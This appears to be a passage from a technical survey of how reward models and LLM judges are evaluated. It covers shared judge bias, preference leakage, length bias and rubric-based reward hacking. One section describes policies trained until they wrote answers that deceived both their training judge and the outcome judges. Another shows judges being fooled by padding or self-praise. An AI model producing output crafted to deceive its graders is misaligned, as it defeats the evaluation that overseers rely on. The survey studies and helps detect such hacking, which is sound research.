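The effect of circularity depends on which stages share a judge or a bias. If the training judge and the outcome judge share a bias, the policy trained with that judge scores too high relative to the other policies. If the benchmark's labels share a bias with the outcome judge, the benchmark appears to predict policy quality better than it does. If the outcome judge is also used to select the checkpoint, selection favors the checkpoints whose scores its bias inflates most.

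One model family can appear at several stages without anyone planning it. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled the Tulu data that trained many of the reward models and helped label parts of the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, was also one of the seven tests for best-of-16. The overlap probably had little effect on the results. The other six tests have answers that can be checked without a judge, so a shared bias can't explain much of the 0.87 correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results.

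Prompts can also recur across evaluations. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) took the chat prompts in *RM-Bench* from AlpacaEval, had GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect answers, and had people check them. The human check helps keep the labels accurate, but a reward model that does well on those prompts may have an advantage on AlpacaEval that doesn't extend to other questions. Malik and colleagues avoided this by using mostly unpublished prompts and checking them for overlap with twenty common tests.

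Two judges can also share errors without being the same model. Models from one family, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, have the same developer and probably much of the same training data. A reward model can also be distilled from another company's judge, meaning that it learned from the judge's answers or verdicts, as when a Llama-based reward model is trained on GPT-4o's preferences. Models with no common history can still have the same bias, such as a preference for long answers. Switching to another company's judge removes an overlap in model or family, but it may leave a distillation link and doesn't remove a bias that most judges have.

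In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the judge came from the same family as the model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, picked out their keywords, and wrote short programs to check whether the policy's answers matched the references in features such as length and markdown. The policy thus learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's style, and GPT-4.1-mini then judged it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, this policy scored 41.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 37.6 for one trained with a scalar Skywork reward model. The overlap may have contributed to that lead but can't fully explain it. A DPO policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's choices scored only 36.7, and Jiang and colleagues' policy also led slightly on IFEval, which uses programs instead of a judge (70.3 against 69.1 for the Skywork policy).

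### How a shared bias changes the result

Let q be the true quality of a policy's answers and b the amount of some feature that the outcome judge wrongly rewards, such as padding. If μ is the strength of that bias, then

measured gain = Δq + μ·Δb

where Δ means the change from the starting policy. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose μ = 0.5. Reward model A raises quality by 2 and leaves the feature alone, so its measured gain is 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Reward model B doesn't improve quality at all but raises the feature by 6, so its measured gain is 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3. B wins, although only A made the policy better. A would win with any judge whose μ is below one third.

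Such a large Δb is most likely when the reward model has the same bias, because training then pushes the policy toward the feature. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a reward model scores answers by q + λb, where λ is the strength of its own bias. Suppose also that training moves every policy the same distance d, and that quality and the feature are independent directions, so Δq² + Δb² = d². The policy then moves in the proportion 1 to λ, which gives

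Δq = d / √(1 + λ²), Δb = λd / √(1 + λ²)

measured gain = d · (1 + λμ) / √(1 + λ²)

With d = 10 and μ = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward model's bias λ | True gain | Change in the feature | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The unbiased reward model gives the best policy, but the measured gain is highest when the reward model's bias matches the judge's (λ = μ). Even the reward model with λ = 1 has a higher measured gain than the unbiased one, though its true gain is 29% smaller. An experimenter who picks reward models by the outcome judge's scores will therefore tend to pick those that share the judge's errors.

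The same mechanism inflates a benchmark's correlation with outcomes. Suppose a reward model's benchmark score is a + νs, where a reflects how well it recognizes quality, s is its taste for the feature, and ν is the bias in the benchmark's labels. If s and Δb are unrelated to a and Δq, the covariance between benchmark scores and measured gains is

Cov(a, Δq) + νμ · Cov(s, Δb)

The second term does not depend on quality. It is positive whenever the labels and the outcome judge are biased in the same direction, because reward models that score the feature more highly produce policies with more of it. For example, let a, s, Δq and Δb each have a variance of 1, let a and Δq correlate at 0.4, and let s and Δb correlate perfectly. If ν and μ are both 0.5, the benchmark's correlation is 0.36 with true quality but 0.52 with the judge's scores. If both are 1, the correlations are 0.28 and 0.70. If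 only the outcome judge is biased, with a coefficient of 0.5, the second term is zero and the measured correlation is slightly too low, at 0.36 instead of 0.40. A correlation can therefore rise because the benchmark and the judge have become more alike, even if the benchmark predicts quality no better.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much a judge favors policies that learned from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a small student model on each set of answers, starting from pretrained models without instruction tuning so the students wouldn't already carry another model's style. The three large models then judged the students against one another on the prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

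The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two students. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%, so the winner depended on the judge. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher, in relative terms, than the two judges' average of 45.95%. For Gemini's student, Gemini's figure was 63.2% and GPT-4o's was 44.9%, which puts Gemini's 16.9% above their average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and the judge can't declare ties, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3 points.

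Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average score over the two tests for each pair of models and each kind of student.

| Pair of models | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
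| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Because the score measures only disagreement between judges, a score near zero could mean that neither judge is biased or that both favor the same student for the same bad reason. Human annotators' comparisons of students' answers on 100 questions help somewhat to distinguish these cases. Relative to the annotators' choices, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. If GPT-4o is biased compared with people but not compared with Llama, Llama may share some of its preferences, and checking one judge against the other can miss the bias entirely.

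Li and colleagues define three ways the judge can be related to the model that writes the training answers. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (meaning it was built from the other or trained on its outputs), or both can belong to the same family. To test inheritance, they had a student of each large model write training answers for a new student, and the large model then judged the new student. To test families, they kept the original students and replaced the judges with other models from the same families.

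| Relation between the writer of the training data and the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

These results come from the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The bias was almost as strong after an extra generation of distillation, so an indirect link can matter about as much as a direct one. It was much smaller between models in the same family, especially distantly related ones. However, the most distantly related judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are also the least capable, and a less discerning judge may show weaker preferences in general, justified or not.

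Most of these figures overstate the risk in a typical reward-model experiment, because the students copied the large models' answers word by word, whereas a reward model only scores answers that the policy writes. The closest match is a DPO experiment in which the large models labeled pairs of answers instead of writing them. Its average score was only 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2). A bias of that size can still reverse a close comparison. The experiment used one pair of students and a fixed set of labels, so it is weak evidence about policy-gradient training.

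Judges asked to identify their own students' answers did about as well as guessing, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why they favor those answers. The answers do carry traces of their teachers, since a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues tried to remove these traces by having another model rewrite the answers. Between the students of GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after changes to style, 9.8% after changes to format and 11.2% after changes to wording. More than half of the leakage remained each time, perhaps because each rewrite removed only one kind of trace.

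Telling the judge to be impartial didn't reduce its bias toward its students. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge human-labeled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured the bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answers minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a warning against bias. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of similar comparisons reduced it to 7.3.

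Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. Three Vicuna models ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in human voting, but the shift is small, the sample is very small, and the two rankings use different prompts.

### Reward models and text from their own lineage

A reward model can favor a certain kind of text even if no LLM judge labeled its training data. Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, using reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Since the scores have no common scale, they converted each reward model's scores into a ranking of the eight answers to each prompt. Reward models ranked text from their own base model, or from its close relatives, higher than the other reward models did. All of them scored the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

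The lean was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's text even higher, which makes sense because that data includes answers written by Tulu.

In the algebra above, b can stand for resemblance to a particular model's text. For example, if the reward model and the outcome judge are both derived from Qwen, training may pull the policy toward Qwen's style, and the judge may then score that style higher. A preference for one model's style can also distort a benchmark if all the right answers come from that model. For this reason, Malik and colleagues drew answers from a wide range of models. For the items on precise instructions, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that differences in general quality wouldn't obscure whether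 an answer followed the instruction.

### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known bias that unrelated judges share, and many reward models have it too. Liu and colleagues wrote every correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models they tested. It picked the correct answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6%, worse than chance, when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

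Policies appear to pick up this bias in training. Liu and colleagues compared four policies trained using PPO with the same settings but with reward models trained on different preference data. They measured how much each policy's Arena-Hard score fell after the correction for length and markdown. Scores fell less for policies whose reward models were better at resisting elaborate wrong answers. Four policies aren't enough to establish a precise relationship, but the direction matches the algebra's prediction that a reward model with a larger λ produces a policy with a larger Δb.

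Comparing raw and length-controlled win rates gives a rough idea of how much length contributes to a gain. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting policy, the method of Li, Fu and Guo raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.9% with ordinary GRPO to 44.2%, and the length-controlled rate from 36.3% to 42.9%. About a fifth of the 8.3-point raw gain therefore disappears under length control.

Length control may remove part of a real improvement, because a policy that learns to include a step it used to leave out gives answers that are both longer and better. It also can't remove a bias that nobody has thought to measure. For example, Raychev and colleagues found the same opening line in 94% of one policy's stories, which has nothing to do with length or markdown.

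### Does agreement with human rankings settle the matter?

The usual defense of LLM judges is that they rank models almost exactly as people do. Li and colleagues cite a Spearman correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard's ranking and the ranking from human votes on the hard prompts in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Such close agreement may make biases like the ones above seem unimportant.

The figure is good evidence about the ordinary chat models it was computed from, which differ widely in quality. A downstream experiment compares policies that start out identical and often end up similar in quality. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, nine reward models produced policies whose average scores differed by only 1.2 points. The same bias distorts the comparison far more when the true differences are this small.

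Some made-up numbers show how much more. Suppose the judge's score is q + μb, and that μb varies between models with a standard deviation of 2, independently of quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 10, as it might across a leaderboard, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at

10 / √(10² + 2²) = 0.98

If quality has a standard deviation of only 1, as it might across policies from one experiment, the correlation is

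1 / √(1² + 2²) = 0.45

The judge and its bias are the same in both cases. A judge's agreement with a leaderboard is therefore a good reason to trust it on large differences, such as a policy's clear improvement in real quality over its starting point, but a poor reason to trust its ranking of several similar policies.

This calculation also assumes that training doesn't change the bias term b. On an ordinary leaderboard, the models come from many developers and were built for many purposes, so b varies more or less by accident. Training against a judge with similar biases raises b systematically, and most for the reward models that share those biases most strongly. The errors then depend on which reward model is being tested, and averaging over more prompts can't remove them. The judge's agreement with people would have to be measured again on policies trained against a similar judge, where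 it may be much lower.

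## What happens to an outcome judge after training against a similar judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without GPT-4.1, using a small judge that imitated a different model. The policy's answers were worthless, but what it had learned from the small judge also misled GPT-4.1 into scoring it above DeepSeek-R1 on creative writing.

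### High gold scores from worthless answers

The experiment uses the gold-evaluator design of Gao and colleagues. The gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 scored answers to train judges from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to copy the gold evaluator's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which gave more reward for scores closer to the gold score. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. The gold evaluator scored the resulting policies on 1,000 new prompts.

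The policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. With the 14B judge, KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent this decline.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge had stopped doing what users asked. Across more than 100 answers, it consistently wrote text that deceived the judge into giving a high score. The gold score alone would have made these judges look like better reward models. The gold evaluator's prompt already included instructions to look for answers crafted to score well and rate them as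 very poor, and adding warnings about this specific behavior didn't help.

The judges' agreement with the gold evaluator on ordinary answers did not predict which outcome would occur. The table reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold evaluator | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell through reward hacking |
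| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell through reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 85.1 | Fell through reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Fell through reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gold evaluator | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gold evaluator | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and the two 4B judges differ by less than a point. The last two judges both learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning. A likely explanation is that a judge trained only on scores makes errors that the gold evaluator doesn't share and can catch. A judge that copies the evaluator's reasoning probably inherits its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge can also exploit the evaluator. The judge has to copy the reasoning fairly well, though. Gold scores fell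 during training for policies trained with 1.7B reasoning judges, and were lower on average for policies trained with 8B judges that had learned from shorter reasoning.

This is the inheritance link from the preference leakage experiments, except that training now pushes the policy toward the shared weakness. Gold-evaluator experiments normally rely on the gold score falling as a safeguard when a policy starts to exploit the judge it is trained against, but here the score rose.

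### Why a second judge missed it

Arena-Hard-V2 has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and math. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The table includes a second Llama-3.1-8B policy, which Liu and colleagues trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers. This policy also learned to deceive. All scores are corrected for style.

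| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The policy trained with the scoring judge faced a new judge, format and set of prompts on this benchmark. Such changes expose a policy that has learned a quirk of one judge, scoring scale or set of questions, but this policy had learned to exploit a more general weakness in how language models grade text. GPT-4.1 shares that weakness, and it still had to read the policy's answer when comparing it with another. New prompts didn't help because the policy had learned a way of answering that worked on almost any prompt.

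Two judges that agree on nearly all ordinary answers can still both be wrong about many of the answers a policy learns to write. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 would deceive the training judge, and half of those would also deceive the outcome judge, then both judges are wrong on 0.05% of ordinary answers, which is too few for a validation study to detect. If training then teaches the policy to write only answers that deceive the training judge, the outcome judge will be wrong half the time. Its error rate rises because training has made the answers that deceive it far more common, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

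Style correction can't remove this kind of error either. The pairwise-trained policy scored 99.2 and 97.2 without the correction, which lowered those scores by only 8 and 11 points.

The change of judge was also smaller than it looks, because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Arena-Hard-V2 offers Gemini 2.5 as an alternative judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for its stability. Their results therefore don't show whether the policies would have exploited a judge from another developer. Policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B didn't reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Chance can also affect whether a policy finds a weakness in the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which the policy collapsed in five of ten seeds, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

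Researchers often guard against circularity by scoring the policies again with a judge from another model family. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), whose method adapts training prompts to the policy, replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the outcome judge, and the method still had the highest average (55.1, against 54.2 for the runner-up). Its lead is therefore unlikely to come from a preference specific to GPT-5-mini, though it could still come from an error that both judges make.

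Most gains under LLM judges probably don't involve deception on this scale. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four LLM judges preferred the trained policy to the starting one in 57% to 62% of comparisons. In a blinded test, a majority of the human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting policy in 8.7%, and there were more ties than under the LLM judges. The test was small and the annotators weren't experts, but their preferences confirmed the direction of the gain.

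In milder failures, the outcome judge doesn't detect the damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge by giving a 0.5 bonus to answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They then trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts with and without the bonus.

| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
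|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising policy lost eight points on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, but scored slightly higher than the other two policies on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard differences are small enough to be noise, but an experimenter who looked only at that benchmark would have had no reason to reject the policy.

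### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A single overall score can't show where a reward went wrong. Rubrics make the fault easier to find because other judges can check the verdict on each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used these verdicts to separate a judge's errors from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met.

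The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a reference panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The four main runs used the same training settings. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in training. (On a separate set of answers, its members matched human experts about as well as experts match each other.)

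Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and computed

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. Requiring unanimity makes this a cautious estimate.

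| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the panel judged unmet. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so it wasn't limited to a small policy.

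A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy is getting worse. When real improvement slows, there are fewer deserved new credits, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also declined on a separate test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. These scores still depend on an LLM's grading, but the grader, GPT-4.1, was from outside the panel.

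The two training judges made similar kinds of errors. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer merely implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge may therefore have the same weaknesses but err less often.

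The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to deceive. The two results are compatible because Mahmoud and colleagues' runs ended before step 500, while the sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment began after step 700. Steps aren't directly comparable between the two set-ups, and a judge that checks many separate criteria may be harder to game than one that gives a single overall score. Still, a judge that has resisted gaming for 475 steps may fail by step 1,000.

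### When the criteria leave out what matters

The second fault appeared in the medical run with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. The three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they didn't. Weak judging can't explain this reversal, because the same models gave both sets of verdicts. The rubric rewarded something that the judges didn't consider better overall.

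Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what it was:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria about correctness or things to avoid. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause of the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this by training with rebalanced rubrics.

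The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Some of the 78.4% therefore reflects those instructions, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. No humans compared the complete answers. The drop in factual correctness is less likely to be a matter of taste, but it also comes from LLM ratings.

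The two comparisons separate the two faults:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a disagreement points to |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge against panel, both using the rubric | Answers and criteria | The training judge misapplies criteria |
| Panel with the rubric against panel without it | Answers and judging models | The criteria omit or underweight something |

Benchmarks of criterion following, such as RABench and PrincipleBench, can detect only the first fault. They take the criterion as given and test whether the reward model judges accordingly. A reward model can therefore earn a perfect benchmark score and still train a worse policy. The criteria themselves can also make a measurable difference. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rubrics written without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 32.0, against 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

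An experimenter who validates such a benchmark should therefore score each policy twice, once on the criteria used in training and once on overall quality. If the benchmark works, it should at least predict the score on the training criteria. If it correlates only weakly with overall quality, the criteria may be the cause. With bad enough criteria, that correlation could even be negative, because the reward model that follows them best would produce the policy with the lowest overall quality.

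In these experiments, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on the science questions. Following an incomplete rubric accurately was still better than following it badly. However, good criteria don't fix a judge that policies can exploit. Policies hacked Liu and colleagues' 14B non-reasoning judge even when it had rubrics written by the gold evaluator.

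### Following a run with two judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps during training, they had both this judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another family, score the policy on prompts from outside the training data. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every training answer.

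On the hard part of HealthBench, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on how the gap changes, not on its size. A judge that is always 20 points too strict lowers its whole curve by 20 points, but can't make the curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a bias that changes with the policy could do that, so they also looked at the answers and found that late in training these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

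If the two judges' scores diverge, something has probably gone wrong, but scores that rise together can mean either that the policy is improving or that it has learned to deceive both judges. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, for example, would have passed the test with gpt-oss-120b as the second judge.

Rubric dropout is meant to slow the decline. At each step, the reward leaves out a random share of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced list, which keeps their rewards comparable. With half of the criteria left out, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. The best scores during training rose less (from 31.2% to 31.5% and from 67.5% to 69.8%), so most of the benefit came after the peak.

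The HealthBench gain may be due to chance. With a 4B policy, dropout raised the average from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same dropout setting reached only 23.1%. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is more than twice the gap between those two runs. That gain means that the way a training run samples criteria can affect the result, so a comparison of reward models has to use the same sampling method for all of them.

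### Warning signs during a run

An experimenter can watch for several signs before scoring the finished policies. None is conclusive alone.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while another judge's score stalls or falls | Yang and colleagues, from about step 240 | Missing if the policy deceives both judges |
| Other judges reject a growing share of newly credited criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues, with the weak judge | Can rise simply because real gains slow down |
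| The self-internalization gap stops closing | Mahmoud and colleagues, with the weak judge | Can't detect faults in the rubric |
| Scores jump suddenly after slow progress | Liu and colleagues, between steps 700 and 1,000 | The policy may have learned a real skill |
| Nearly every answer earns the top reward | Liu and colleagues, with most policies | The prompts may be too easy |
| Answers get much longer or hit the length limit | Mahmoud and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Better answers can also be longer |
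| One phrase or layout spreads across unrelated prompts | Yang and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Some tasks call for a fixed format |

The self-internalization gap needs no second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues give the policy the rubric, have it write answers y, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)] per token

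The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy ordinarily behaves more like it would if it could read the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't help show when to stop the runs with the weak judge. But the gap measures only how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the judges without the rubric preferred the starting policy.

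Some researchers also track entropy, which measures how varied the policy's word choice is. In Yang and colleagues' ResearchQA runs, entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it, which fits the repetitive answers they saw. But Gupta and Joshi advise against treating entropy as a sign of a healthy run. A policy can also become less varied just because it has become more certain of good answers.

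No fixed number of training steps is safe. In six of Wang and colleagues' eight runs with an added bias, hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and in the other two it never appeared. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already occurred more often in good answers. Once it started, it spread quickly. In five of the six affected runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, so checks every few hundred steps could miss the whole transition.

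Reading the answers is the simplest check, and it exposed the deception that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both missed. It is best to read the highest-scoring answers first, because exploited weaknesses are most common there. A surprising ranking is another reason to read the answers. If an 8B Llama policy beats a tuned 70B Llama model by 53 points on creative writing, an experimenter should be suspicious before crediting the reward model.

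## Choosing outcome measures independent of the judge under test

Reading the answers can expose a policy that exploits its judge's errors, but it can't rank nine policies that all write sensible answers and differ only slightly in quality. Ranking them requires a systematic measure that doesn't share the training judge's errors.

| Measure | What it may share with the training judge | Cost | What it misses |
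|---|---|---|---|
| Blind votes by users | A taste for length and style | Thousands of votes for a handful of policies | Errors that users can't spot |
| Ratings by experts | Little, if the experts don't consult an LLM | Up to an hour per comparison | Small differences, because ratings are few |
| Tasks with checkable answers | No judge bias | Low | Any quality that a program can't check |
| LLM judges from other families | Weaknesses common to most language models | Moderate | Errors that all the judges make |
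| LLM judges without the criteria | The judges' biases, but not gaps in the criteria | Low | Whether the policy followed the criteria |

### Blind human votes

Frick and colleagues ran the main human-vote study for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They chose nine popular, general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Each reward model labeled the DPO training pairs for a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine resulting policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models.

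Frick and colleagues converted the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The table's last two columns come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary by Frick, Li and colleagues, and describe the reward models themselves on a set of hard prompts. Accuracy is how often a reward model chose the same answer as a human voter. Ranking agreement is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of 20 chat models and the voters' ranking.

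| Reward model | Policy's Arena score (95% interval) | Accuracy | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (untrained policy) | 1178 (1168–1187) | | |
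| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Four of the nine policies scored no higher than the untrained model's 1178. Their deficits are well within the margin of error, so training probably did them little harm, but voters saw no benefit either. The top four are clearly better than the untrained model, and the best closed about three quarters of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228. But only 44 points separate the best and worst policies, which means the best would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. The largest, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the policy trained with InternLM2's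 7B model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20B model.

### What predicted the votes

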